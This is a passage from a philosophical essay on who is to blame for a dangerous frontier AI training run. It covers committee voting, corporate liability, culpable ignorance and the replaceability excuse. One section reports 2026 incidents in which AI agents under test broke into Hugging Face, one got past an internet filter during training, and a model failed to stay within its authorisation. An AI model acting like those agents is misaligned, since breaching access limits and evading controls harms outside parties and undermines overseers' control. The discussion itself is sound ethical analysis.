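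The direct vote also has a drawback. It would put the committee on record as saying that the tests are adequate, that the containment is adequate, that the run may launch if both are adequate, and yet that it may not launch. List and Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that when propositions are connected in this way, no voting rule can accept every consistent set of individual opinions, treat all members alike, decide every proposition by the same method and still guarantee a complete and consistent collective view. A committee that wants consistent reasons for its decisions will sometimes have to overrule a majority of its members on at least one proposition.

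Suppose the committee votes on whether each requirement is met, and the run launches. C is the easiest to blame, having voted that both were met and supported the launch. A and B could each have prevented the launch, because each requirement passed by a single vote. But A would have had to say that the tests were inadequate while believing they were adequate. It seems wrong to blame A for answering the committee's question honestly.

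But A still has a responsibility after the vote. A knows the firm's rule, can count the votes and can tell the chief executive that two of the three members think the run is unsafe. If A tells no one, A is to blame for staying silent.

Braham and van Hees describe two problems in assigning responsibility within groups. Responsibility is fragmented when different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. For instance, only B and C approved the containment, so they would be responsible if the system escaped because containment was weak. Only A and C approved the tests, so they would be responsible for harm that better tests would have caught. There is a responsibility void when none of the people whose actions combined to produce an outcome is responsible for it.

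The committee comes much closer to a void if the firm adds a third requirement, such as adequate monitoring during the run. Suppose each member doubts a different requirement and accepts the other two. All three requirements pass by two votes to one, so the run launches although every member opposes it. Adding safety requirements therefore doesn't guarantee that any member thinks an approved run is safe.

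Even in this case, somebody chose the procedure. List holds that individuals can be responsible for designing an organisation, authorising its decisions or carrying them out, if they did so knowingly and voluntarily. A chief executive who knew that the committee could approve a run its members opposed cannot use its approval as an excuse. The firm can easily fix the procedure by requiring a majority for each requirement and another for the launch itself. It might then have to explain why it rejected a run that had met every requirement, but it could reasonably say that most members doubted that everything was in order.

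### Whether blaming the firm protects the people in it

Blaming the firm can be convenient for the people who run it. A company cannot go to prison, and its shareholders ultimately bear the cost of a fine. The chief executive can express the firm's regret without admitting to any decision of their own.

British law shows that this worry is real. Prosecutors charged the ferry company with manslaughter, but in 1990 the judge ordered an acquittal because they could not show that any one senior person was guilty of it. Parliament eventually responded with the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, which lets courts convict an organisation because of how its senior managers ran it. Under the Act, no individual can be guilty of aiding the organisation's offence. Prosecutors can still charge a manager with ordinary manslaughter, but they must then prove that manager's own guilt,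 which they could not do in 1990.

The reply is that the firm deserves blame in addition to its members, not instead of them. List compares a firm's action to a person's. A person's brain and muscles contribute to an action, but the person is the one who acts. Unlike muscles, a firm's members are agents themselves, so they must also answer for their parts in what it does. An inquiry into the launch could blame the firm for relying on a procedure that ignored its members' doubts, the chief executive for adopting that procedure, and C for approving bad containment.

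This answers the philosophical objection, though not the practical one, since an inquiry may well stop once the firm has paid. But refusing to blame firms is also risky in practice, because investigators who cannot blame the organisation may instead blame whoever was nearest to the accident. When Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg, prosecutors charged only the safety driver.

In the original standing case, there is little need to blame the firm itself. The chief executive approves the run personally, and if they have read the 2% estimate, there is no gap in responsibility. Blaming the firm matters more when it has spread a decision so widely that each person's fault is small.

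### Thompson's three models

Under what Thompson calls the hierarchical model, blame falls on whoever has the most authority. Max Weber gave a classic version in his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*. He thought an official's honour lay in carrying out even a mistaken order as conscientiously as if he agreed with it, while a leader's honour lay in taking personal responsibility for what he did.

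Under this model, the chief executive is to blame for the run, and the engineers are excused. The model is attractive because everyone knows in advance who will have to answer for a disaster. But under it, the safety researcher who left early for her holiday is also excused. It is also little help in assigning blame for the launch committee's decision, which the chief executive delegated to a group with no one in charge.

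The collective model, which blames the organisation as a whole, may be a sensible way to decide who should pay compensation, since the firm has more money than any engineer. But it gives no way to distinguish A, who opposed the launch, from C, who supported it.

Under the personal model, which Thompson prefers, each person is judged separately by what they caused and how willingly they acted. A and C both helped cause the launch, because each voted for a requirement that passed by one vote, but only C wanted the run to launch. This is the best of the three models for deciding who deserves criticism, but it needs detailed evidence about votes, warnings and instructions, most of which the firm holds. The model is much harder to use if the firm keeps no record of who objected.

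### Two analogies from law

International criminal law holds superiors responsible for some crimes they did not order. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a military commander can be guilty of crimes committed by forces under the commander's effective control. Prosecutors must show that the commander knew or, in the circumstances, should have known about the crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within the commander's power to prevent or punish them. A looser version of the rule covers civilian superiors.

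The words "within their power" matter because rank alone was not enough to uphold the conviction of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba. The court convicted him in 2016 of crimes that his troops committed in the Central African Republic. Its appeals judges acquitted him two years later, in part because the trial judges had not properly considered how hard it was for him to control and investigate troops in a foreign country.

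Command responsibility fits the directors in the standing case better than it fits the chief executive. The directors fail to prevent what someone else does, while the chief executive approves the run and is answerable for that decision even if no subordinate does wrong. The doctrine would fit the chief executive if researchers secretly ran the system outside the limits the firm had set. The doctrine also presupposes that subordinates have committed a serious crime, and a reckless training run may be legal.

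The US responsible-corporate-officer doctrine was made for ordinary companies. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court considered the case of John Park, president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors had found rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971. Park said he had assigned the problem to subordinates he trusted. A jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $50 on each of five counts.

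The Supreme Court upheld the conviction. Prosecutors had to show that Park's position gave him the authority to prevent food from being stored among rodents, or to correct the violation promptly, and that he failed to do so. They did not have to prove that he intended the violation or took part in it. An officer who was powerless to prevent or correct a violation has a defence.

The $50 fines fit the purpose of this kind of liability, which is to give senior people a reason to check on their subordinates. It can apply to someone who deserves little moral blame. It also requires a statute to have been violated, and the law on contaminated food is far more specific than any general duty not to endanger humanity. But *Park* does show why delegating a task is not always an excuse, since Park already knew about the problems in Philadelphia when inspectors reached Baltimore. An executive can likewise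 delegate the testing of a system and still be to blame for not checking that it happened, especially if the last set of tests was a failure.

### What executives showed they could do in 2026

Executives sometimes say that competition leaves them little choice. The events of 2026 allow a partial check on how much choice they have.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

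On 20 September another agent got past an internet filter during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training of its most capable models involving tool use, Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). Days later, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authorisation.

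In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said that it too had stopped some work, halting outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and pausing some of its riskier training for several weeks.

After this, neither firm's leaders can easily claim that they cannot stop. But most of these decisions followed incidents, and a delay of a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a model. These decisions don't show that an executive would cancel a run because of an internal estimate of 2%, before anything had gone wrong. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of that kind of restraint, since the reported reason was a test result.

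In February, Anthropic's leaders had instead used their power over terms to loosen a safety commitment. The company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), a new version of its policy dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leaders had the power to make this decision, whether or not a competitor's progress is a good reason to continue.

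Dropping the pledge changed what other people could demand of Anthropic, though the company kept the power to pause and used it six months later. An engineer who thought the safeguards inadequate could no longer ask management to keep its word, and instead had to persuade management that a pause was wise. Withdrawing a promise openly is better than breaking it, but anyone who took a job because of the promise still has a complaint.

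### How developers describe their own power

Developers tend to describe a much narrower range of choices. In *Excuses, excuses* (2025), Tricia Griffin, Brian Green and Jos Welie argue that AI developers are central to the business and science of AI but marginal as moral agents, and that this is unjustifiable. They examine what developers told earlier researchers about their work. According to Devdiscourse's *‘Problem of many hands’ shields AI developers from blame* (2025), they draw on 12 empirical studies and find four common excuses: the developer did not intend the harm, could not have known about it, had to follow instructions, or could not have prevented something inevitable.

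The excuse that developers were following instructions bears most directly on authority. According to Devdiscourse's account of the research, the pressure to comply is real, but developers often choose a model's settings and decide how well it must perform. Someone who sets the threshold for passing a safety test has made a decision, even if a manager chose the project. The developers in these studies also described tight deadlines, opaque company policies and managers who ignored their concerns. Some had deliberately written poor code when asked to build something they thought unethical, which suggests that they had some power but no legitimate way to use it.

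Other interviews had similarly mixed results. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* reports on interviews with 27 AI engineers, who often thought that the questions in responsible AI guidelines were not within their "agency, capability, or responsibility" to address. Of these, only a lack of agency is a lack of power. An engineer who lacks the capability may need training or help, and one who says it isn't their responsibility is making a moral claim that could be mistaken. The bioethicist Mildred Cho describes some machine-learning developers who distanced themselves from possible harms and others who felt responsible for reducing them. There was also uncertainty about how much one developer in a company should do.

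Griffin interviewed more than 40 developers for her doctorate. In Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, she says that the companies that deploy AI, or their chief executives, should be legally responsible, but that developers should still have to account for their choices. She is sceptical of predictions of a robot apocalypse, so her argument does not depend on catastrophic risk.

In 40 of these interviews, conducted in 2022, she asked most of the developers whether they could pause a project or withdraw part of a product to investigate a possible harm. Seventeen, nearly half of those who answered, said they could. Another 13 said they could only take the matter to a manager, and seven said they lacked the authority. These answers are self-reported, and withdrawing part of a product is a much smaller step than stopping a frontier training run.

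She also asked whether developers *should* have this authority. Sixteen said yes, but 18 thought they should only be able to raise the problem with someone more senior. The second view is reasonable, because if any of 100 engineers could halt any project, the firm might never finish one. But engineers would still have a duty to report problems, so a lack of authority would not excuse someone who notices a danger and tells nobody.

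## What each person knew or should have known

An engineer who never notices a danger may have a better excuse than one who notices it and keeps quiet, but that depends on what the first engineer failed to know and why. *On complicity and compromise* counts people as complicit only if they knew, or were to blame for not knowing, both that they were helping someone else to act and that the act was wrong.

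Most people at the firm in the standing case know that they contribute, since an engineer who writes code for the run knows that the run will use it. Far more could say they did not know the run was wrong. Some may never have heard of the 2% estimate, which is ignorance of a fact. Others may have read it and thought 2% an acceptable risk, which is a moral mistake if the run is wrong. Philosophers generally accept that factual ignorance can excuse people, but they disagree about whether moral ignorance can.

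The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes a plausible argument that people who do what they believe to be wrong aren't excused merely because they don't strictly know it is wrong. So an engineer who privately thinks a training run is reckless can't use the lack of proof as an excuse.

### "Could and should have known"

The fact that someone could have known about a danger is not enough to make them blameworthy for not knowing, as Gideon Rosen (1999) shows in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*. Ed is walking in the woods and strays onto your unmarked land. He could have checked the property lines at the town office, but nobody expects walkers to do that. Even if someone had slipped a map into his backpack, he would have had no reason to look for it. He is not to blame for his ignorance or for the trespass. He would be to blame if you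 had put up clear signs and he had carelessly missed them.

People can also have a duty to know things they couldn't easily find out. Rosen thinks an expert trusted with a high-stakes decision may be at fault for not knowing something that was extremely difficult to discover. This applies most to the safety researcher and the chief executive in the standing case.

An engineer who sees only one component of the system can use part of Ed's defence. Suppose he writes software that divides calculations among thousands of chips, and the 2% estimate is in a folder he can't open. He couldn't have known the figure, and he may have had no reason to suspect a particular fault, such as weak containment. But he has heard the leaders of his industry warn of catastrophe, and ignoring those warnings is more like walking past a sign than like failing to visit the town office. He should at least have asked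 whether they applied to this run. If a manager he had good reason to trust gave him a detailed but false answer, he has probably done enough.

Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, defend a similar standard for civilian AI systems that end up in wars. They hold developers responsible for uses they could reasonably have foreseen, whether or not they did foresee them. If an evil machine I had never heard of killed a stranger whenever I took ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds, I could not reasonably have foreseen the death. If I throw a rock at someone's head, I am responsible for the injury even if I refused to think about what would happen, because I could reasonably have foreseen it. Trusilo and Danks don't say exactly where reasonable foresight ends. A catastrophe from the run is much less likely than an injury from the rock, but it is foreseeable,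 because somebody at the firm has estimated its probability.

How much employees can easily learn about the risks of AI depends partly on their employer. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's 1,000 largest listed companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that people did not intend. The sample leaves out several frontier developers because they were not publicly listed. Staff at a company that publishes nothing about misalignment have a better excuse for not knowing about it than staff at Anthropic, whose own filing warns investors of existential risk, but only slightly better, because they can read other firms' warnings too.

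### Rosen's argument that ignorance nearly always excuses

It is harder to judge an employee who avoids the literature on AI risk. Suppose she has never read a paper on the subject because she thinks it is science fiction. She doesn't believe that she is neglecting anything. Rosen (2004), in *Skepticism about moral responsibility*, gives an argument that would excuse her, and nearly everyone else as well. FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, reconstructs it in detail. In short:

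1. People are to blame for a wrong act either directly or because they are to blame for something earlier that led to it.
2. They are directly to blame only if they knew, when they acted, that they had most reason not to do it.
3. If they didn't know, they are to blame only if their ignorance was their own fault.
4. Their ignorance was their own fault only if they had earlier neglected a duty to inquire or reflect, and knew at the time that they were neglecting it.
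5. So every blameworthy act either goes against the person's own best judgement or results from an earlier act that did.

Mason attributes to Michael Zimmerman the view that people are to blame for their ignorance only if it results from akrasia, which means acting against your own best judgement. On this view, to blame an employee for not knowing about a risk, we would have to find a moment when she realised that she ought to read about it and decided not to. If she has always thought reading about it a waste of time, there may be no such moment.

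Rosen then argues that we should never confidently blame anyone. Harman (2011) notes in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* that this conclusion needs an additional premise, that we never know whether someone acted with clear-eyed akrasia, meaning knowingly against their better judgement. Rosen thinks people's minds are too hard to read for us to know this, since someone who seems to have acted that way may have briefly changed their mind. For example, Eric Poehlman, who committed scientific fraud at the University of Vermont, told a court that altering data had come to seem right to him because the people in his lab depended on grants for their salaries.

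FitzPatrick finds this premise easy to reject, because he often knows, while eating a third helping of ice cream in a week, that he shouldn't be. Feeling guilty while acting is also good but imperfect evidence of akrasia, since people can feel guilty about things they don't think are wrong. An employee who feels ashamed on the way to work each morning has probably not persuaded herself that the work is fine.

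FitzPatrick takes the first five steps more seriously because they would excuse many confident wrongdoers. His example is Mr Potter, the ruthless businessman in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, who thinks ruining poor families is acceptable business. Potter may never have doubted this, so his ignorance may not result from any failure he recognised as one.

FitzPatrick would instead ask what Potter could reasonably have been expected to do about his ignorance. Potter can understand moral objections and has lived for years in the same town as people who raise them, but he dismisses them out of arrogance and laziness. FitzPatrick thinks this makes him culpable. Rosen could reply that Potter doesn't recognise his arrogance as a vice, so we have to ask whether he is to blame for *that* ignorance, and so on back into his childhood. FitzPatrick sees no reason to keep going back if Potter could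 reasonably have been expected to know better.

FitzPatrick has the stronger argument. Rosen's view implies, implausibly, that people who are too arrogant ever to suspect they might be wrong have an excellent excuse. But FitzPatrick's view requires us to decide what it is reasonable to expect of someone, and people will disagree about that. It seems fairly clear that we can expect the employee to understand the risk, because she reads difficult technical papers for a living and has colleagues who could explain it to her in an afternoon. Expecting the same of the payroll clerk would be less reasonable.

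### When ignorance is as bad as knowledge

Avoiding the literature looks worse if the employee suspects what she would find in it. *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), by the legal philosopher Alex Sarch, begins with the chief executive of an imaginary car company, who suspects that managers are faking emissions tests. His advisers offer to investigate, but he tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters and never to mention the matter again. The tests are fraudulent, and although he doesn't know this, US courts could treat him as if he did.

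Sarch defines wilful ignorance as seriously suspecting that something is true, without being practically certain of it, and deliberately failing to take reasonably available steps to find out. A courier who thinks there is a 30% to 40% chance that a suitcase contains drugs, and chooses not to look, can be wilfully ignorant. Sarch adds that the required level of suspicion may depend on how much harm is at stake.

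An employee can seriously suspect that a run is dangerous even if the risk is only 2%. She could think it 40% likely that experts have good evidence of a 2% risk, and the 40% is the measure of her suspicion. She would then meet the test for serious suspicion without a lower threshold.

Courts usually say that wilful ignorance is as culpable as knowledge. Sarch thinks this is only sometimes true. In his view, someone who does a prohibited thing while wilfully ignorant of the crucial fact is as culpable as someone who does it knowingly in the same circumstances, if the ignorant person's failure to find out was itself a sufficiently serious breach of the duty to inform oneself. Acting despite a suspicion is already reckless, and the breach adds to that culpability. In *Sarch, Alexander. Criminally Ignorant*, a review of Sarch's book, Ferzan says these two kinds of culpability are together equivalent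 to knowledge. According to *Knowledge by Any Other Name*, Sarch also requires that the person knew they could investigate without undue harm.

Sarch writes about criminal law, but his reasoning is also useful for moral blame. Suppose the employee suspects that the papers would persuade her, fears having to quit her job and asks her friends to stop sending them. She is then about as much to blame as a colleague who read the papers, concluded that the run was reckless and kept working. If she always meant to read them but kept forgetting, she is merely careless. If reading about extinction gives her panic attacks, she may have a good reason to avoid the papers, though she could ask someone she trusts for a short summary.

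Some cases in between are harder. Sarch imagines a host who serves a salad dressing that might contain seafood to a guest who is allergic to it. The host should have realised this, but dislikes the guest and so never thinks of it. Some philosophers would call this wilful ignorance. Sarch doesn't, because the host never consciously suspected anything, but he argues that the law should treat some people like this as reckless and not merely negligent. *Beyond Willful Ignorance* argues that courts, by their own reasoning, should also count some reckless ignorance as knowledge. An employee who repeatedly puts off reading about a danger she suspects might fall under that rule, even if she never decided to remain ignorant.

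### The employee who has thought about it

None of this applies to people who have studied the risk and sincerely think their work does more good than harm. Participants in a 2025 online discussion argued about how much to blame such people. The discussion began when Nate Soares, a prominent critic of frontier AI development, called for people to speak more courageously about AI danger. One participant replied that courage also required calling the people who build these systems evil.

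An employee who works on capabilities at Anthropic thought that this work reduced existential risk overall, but put the chance that it was a terrible and immensely harmful mistake at around 25%. The employee thought capabilities work at other AI companies was probably quite bad for the world, but argued that taking such a job did not usually violate a basic moral duty, because most people who took one didn't believe the work would do the harm its critics expected. The employee compared them with people who promoted communism in the late nineteenth century, and said those people were not unusually evil, whatever happened later.

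Critics answered that ignorance of consequences doesn't remove responsibility for them. One said that if you work hard for a company that turns out to be a scam, you bear some responsibility for helping its victims. The same critic pointed out that companies can be liable for harm from their products even when they followed every safety procedure. The employee conceded that it was reasonable to accuse people at the major AI companies of negligence or wilful ignorance, and that this might even be the main moral failing of many of them, but thought that most people would fail in the same way.

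The scam and product examples are weaker than they look, because people can owe repair or compensation without being to blame. The charge of negligence is much stronger because it concerns how people formed their beliefs. It also holds even if most people would be equally careless. For example, a pilot who skips a checklist may be no lazier than a shopper who doesn't read a label, but is much more to blame.

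The employee had said that working at an AI company takes less of a failure of character than working at a tobacco company, though its effects could be much worse. A critic called this special pleading, arguing that tobacco kills about eight million people a year while superintelligent AI could kill about eight billion. The critic thought AI workers felt superior mainly because society had spent decades stigmatising the tobacco industry and had not yet done the same to theirs.

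Comparing tobacco's eight million actual deaths a year with eight billion possible ones is unfair, but weighting the possible deaths by their probability doesn't help the employee much. The 2% risk in the standing case amounts to 160 million expected deaths, as many as tobacco causes in 20 years. The employee also accepted that a typical AI job does more expected harm than a tobacco job, and that someone who shared the critic's beliefs and took an AI job anyway would show a worse failure of character than a tobacco worker.

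Nobody who joins a tobacco company today can seriously doubt that cigarettes kill, but informed people do doubt that AI will. A tobacco employee of the 1950s is a closer comparison, because the evidence then was growing but still disputed. That employee had an excuse that staff at a frontier AI firm lack, because tobacco companies told their workers and the public that the danger was unproven, while the heads of leading AI firms have said publicly that their products might end in disaster.

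*Ignorance as an excuse, formally* (2025) follows the philosopher Rik Peels, who thinks ignorance fully excuses people only when they disbelieve the truth or have never considered it. The employee who sees a 25% chance that the work is a grave mistake has considered that possibility and doesn't flatly disbelieve it, so they need a different defence. They can sincerely believe that the work is justified despite that chance.

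That belief may be true, but it doesn't follow from the work being probably beneficial. Suppose an employee has a 25% doubt that the work is beneficial, and that it lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million if they are right. If it would raise the chance by the same amount if they are wrong, the work saves 4,000 lives in expectation, assuming a population of 8 billion. If the harm would be three times as large as the benefit, the two cancel out, and if it would be ten times as large, the work causes 14,000 deaths in expectation. An employee with this much doubt therefore needs good reason to think that the possible harm is less than three times the possible benefit. Anyone who thinks that avoiding harm takes priority over providing benefits, or that people should be asked before others endanger them, would demand more.

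The employee was right that a mistaken belief about AI risk does not make an ordinary colleague evil. A worker who has examined the evidence carefully may deserve little blame even if the project is wrong, but that doesn't mean sincerity is enough to excuse someone. Rosen supposes, for the sake of argument, that President Truman's decision to bomb Hiroshima was wrong. He would excuse Truman if Truman had reviewed the moral considerations as carefully as the gravity of the decision required. Few people choosing a job at an AI company have examined the moral considerations with anything like that care.

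### Disagreement and self-interest

Disagreement about AI risk among well-informed people both helps and hurts this excuse. An employee who shares the view of respected experts probably wasn't negligent in reaching it, but knowing that equally careful people think the work is reckless is a reason to be less confident. Suppose an employee puts the chance that the work is a grave mistake at 5%, and an equally well-informed friend puts it at 45%. If neither can explain the other's error, splitting the difference gives 25%. Philosophers dispute whether people should move that far, but an employee who doesn't move at all needs some reason to trust their own judgement over the friend's, beyond the fact that it is their own.

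Agreement among colleagues is weaker evidence than it appears. If 100 people consider joining a firm and 80 decide that its work is too dangerous, the 20 who join will all have colleagues who agree with them. FitzPatrick imagines Potter spending his time at a club for ruthless capitalists, surrounded by people who share his opinions and whose fortunes are tied to his. This makes his mistakes harder for him to see, but FitzPatrick points out that he chose to spend his time there. An employee can do better by asking former colleagues why they left, or by asking critics to find the flaw in the case for staying.

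Motivated reasoning weakens the excuse further. Bjornsson's *Explaining Away Epistemic Skepticism* describes Vera, who knows that a vase might be standing outside a door. She thinks she is entitled to risk breaking it, because a museum that leaves fragile objects in such places has only itself to blame. This view is self-serving, and at first glance she seems blameworthy despite believing it.

Motivated reasoning is hard to detect in oneself, particularly when one's salary, friendships and shares depend on the answer. One test is whether an employee would accept the same argument from a rival. The Anthropic employee passes part of this test by being willing to say that capabilities work elsewhere is probably harmful. But the employee's defence then depends on believing that Anthropic is different, and bias in favour of one's own employer would show in that belief. Anthropic may be different,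 and the employee may have chosen it for that reason. The risk of bias is a reason to check the argument again, preferably with someone who has nothing to gain from it, but it does not show that the argument is wrong.

### The executive who states the risk and goes ahead

A chief executive who has publicly put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more can't claim not to have known about the risk, as a more secretive executive might try to. Stating the risk is better than hiding it, since it gives employees, investors and governments a chance to object, but disclosure alone doesn't reduce the risk.

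The executive can still say that the risk seemed worth taking, and Rosen's argument makes this a surprisingly strong defence. In his 1999 notes, a woman called Bonnie takes a taxi from a parent waiting in the rain with two children. She knows she has no right to it, but doesn't think the family's interests count for much. A virus has changed her values, and she has since examined the arguments for caring about other people and honestly found them unconvincing. Rosen thinks she is not to blame, because it is not her fault that she doesn't know how much other people matter. By the same reasoning, an executive who sincerely gave too little weight to the lives of strangers could be blameless for risking all of them.

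Some philosophers reject this conclusion by treating moral and factual ignorance differently. An executive who had good but misleading evidence that the risk was one in a billion has an excuse. An executive who believed the 2% figure and thought it acceptable has no excuse, because caring too little about other people is a large part of what we blame wrongdoers for. This seems the better view of Bonnie, with or without the virus. It is less clearly right about an executive who cares a great deal about strangers but makes a mistake about something difficult, such as whether stopping would leave a more reckless rival in the lead. That executive could use Truman's defence, but would have to show a review as thorough as the stakes required, one that included the strongest objections from people free to make them and said what evidence would lead the firm to stop.

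### Whether it pays to know less

If knowledge increases blame, the result seems perverse. Two engineers might do identical work on a training run, though one has spent years studying AI risk and the other has never thought about it. The engineer who took the trouble to learn would be more to blame, and anyone who wants to avoid blame would have a reason not to learn about the risks.

Deciding to stop reading would itself be wilful ignorance. Sarch thinks the law needs a doctrine of wilful ignorance because people could otherwise profit from crimes while carefully avoiding the facts that would convict them. An engineer who never thought about the risk is also to blame for failing to do so, if someone in that job should have.

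An engineer who understands how the system might fail has options that an uninformed colleague lacks. They can warn others, ask for a specific test or refuse to work on the most dangerous part. They deserve credit for learning about the risk, and if they use what they learned to make the training run safer, they may be less to blame than the colleague who knew nothing. They deserve more blame only if they learn that the run is reckless and then carry on as if they hadn't.

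Sarch argues that when employees culpably keep colleagues ignorant, courts can have grounds to treat the company as knowing the hidden information. So if the chief executive in the standing case restricted the 2% estimate to three people to keep the engineers from objecting, this would give the engineers a better excuse, but not the firm.

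## Whether being replaceable reduces blame

An engineer who has read the 2% estimate and thinks the run is reckless can't claim ignorance, but can still say that somebody else would have done the work. People who say this usually make three claims: that declining would change nothing, that taking part is therefore permissible, and that they are therefore less to blame than someone who couldn't be replaced.

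An engineer's effect on the risk of harm can differ from how much blame she deserves. Suppose an engineer asks around and sincerely concludes that a colleague would otherwise take the job, but the post would have stayed empty. Joining made the training run more likely, but the honest mistake counts in the engineer's favour. A second engineer joins for the money and unknowingly keeps out a reckless applicant who would have switched off the safety checks. People are safer because she joined, but she deserves no credit for that. If she thought her work would make a catastrophe more likely, she is to blame for being willing to do it.

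Whether someone else would step in still matters. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2014) argues that every moral theory should treat making a difference as one important consideration. If declining to take part would change nothing, one reason to decline disappears, and we have to ask whether any others remain.

### The weapons scientist and George

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this defence in a 1975 paper, which a Polish journal later published in translation as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). In his example, a scientist takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Few people find this persuasive, since a hired killer or a police torturer could say the same. Glover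 argues that anyone who judges acts by their consequences will struggle to explain what is wrong with it.

Asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't help, in his view. Following David Lyons, he argues that a fair version of the question must describe the act in full. We would have to ask what would happen if every qualified biologist took such a job whenever an equally qualified one would otherwise have taken it, and he thinks little would change. Leaving out what other people will do can lead to terrible decisions. For example, a country might disarm because it would be good if every country did, and then be destroyed because no other country had.

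Glover looks for effects that the replaceability defence leaves out. A scientist who declines the job can look for more useful work, which the other applicants may not care about doing. Refusing on principle can make the research a little less respectable among colleagues, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against the research without seeming a hypocrite. Some effects also reinforce themselves. Glover calls these spirals and gives the example of a run on a currency, in which each sale lowers confidence and leads to more sales.

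Glover thinks these effects often defeat the defence, but not always. If the scientist has no influence, a large family and almost no chance of other work, the consequences may favour taking the job. He thinks we should then accept this result rather than look for an absolute rule against it.

In *Against Utilitarianism*, an extract from a 1973 book, Bernard Williams imagines George, who has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health and small children. An older chemist can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. If George refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal. If he accepts, his family will be better off and the weapons will probably arrive more slowly. Utilitarians, who believe people should do whatever has the best overall consequences, would think it obvious that he should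 accept.

Williams objects that this leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) calls the view he attacks "negative responsibility", under which George would be responsible for his rival's zeal as well as for his own work. Williams also doesn't think that side effects of the kind Glover lists can change the verdict. George isn't well known enough to set an example, and if taking the job is for the best, a utilitarian must regard his guilt about it as irrational.

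Glover argues that when people refuse to take part in order to keep their own hands clean, others may suffer for it. He retells a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* in which an angel pulls a wicked old woman out of a lake of fire with an onion she once gave to a beggar. When other sinners grab hold, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks. Glover suspects that we approve of such refusals partly because we confuse judging acts with judging people. We admire someone who can't bring himself to do a terrible thing, and wrongly infer that he was right to refuse.

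Glover uses this distinction to defend people who make the wrong choice for admirable reasons, but it also allows for blaming people whose choice wasn't wrong. Showing that the job would have gone to someone else shows at most that taking it did no damage, not that the person who took it was blameless. Most of us would think worse of George's rival, who is keen to develop the weapons, than of George, who would be doing it reluctantly for his children. Replaceability can't explain that difference, because each could replace the other.

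The engineers in the standing case mostly have a weaker defence than George. They can probably earn a good living elsewhere, and the next engineer in line need not be any keener than they are. (Someone who joins in order to do the work more carefully than a replacement would is offering a different defence, which depends on what they manage to change.)

### A substitute is not a surplus

A training run that needs 60 engineers would continue despite any single refusal in two quite different situations. In one, 60 engineers work on it and 40 wait in reserve. In the other, all 100 work on it.

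Suppose a training run needs 60 engineers and 100 are available. If all 100 are working and one refuses, the other 99 carry on. If only 60 are working and one refuses, the run fails unless someone who has not yet taken part agrees to join. An engineer among the 60 who says "it would have happened anyway" is therefore relying on a wrong that another person has not yet committed. That person may have doubts too, particularly after hearing why the post is vacant. An engineer among the 100 has better grounds for predicting that a refusal would change nothing, but can't say that anyone was waiting to take over.

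Gardner thinks these cases differ in some ways but support the same conclusion. Like his arms dealer, the two engineers can appeal to what others would have done only if they took part in order to prevent it.

Many people reject the excuse that someone else would have done the same thing. Hardly anyone would excuse a hired killer because another killer would have taken the contract at the same price and the victim would have died either way. If this did excuse him, as Thompson pointed out, it would also excuse the next killer in line. It would also be strange for blame to depend on a rival the killer didn't know about. If two killers made the same decision for the same money, and only one had a rival waiting but neither knew which, it would be strange to blame that one less.

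Knowing that a substitute would do the job could reduce a hired killer's blame, but only if he would otherwise have refused, and most hired killers wouldn't have. An engineer can likewise ask whether they would still work on a training run if they knew that refusing would stop it. An engineer who would refuse in that case has some concern for the people at risk, and is somewhat less to blame than one who would carry on regardless. The blame is lower because of that concern, not because a replacement exists.

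After attending Eichmann's trial, Hannah Arendt discussed the excuse that "somebody else could and would have" in *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (Arendt, 2023), a reprinted essay. She accepts that bureaucracies treat people as expendable cogs and that the excuse accurately describes how they work. Hitler once called himself the only irreplaceable man in Germany, and she thinks he was correct. If being replaceable were an excuse, only he would have been to blame. But a court tries people, not systems, and asks the defendant why he became a cog or remained one. The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Ethics of Eichmann's Defense* (2016) compares Eichmann to a murderer who points out that, statistically, someone would probably have been killed there anyway. The murderer may be right, but he is talking as if he had only observed the crime.

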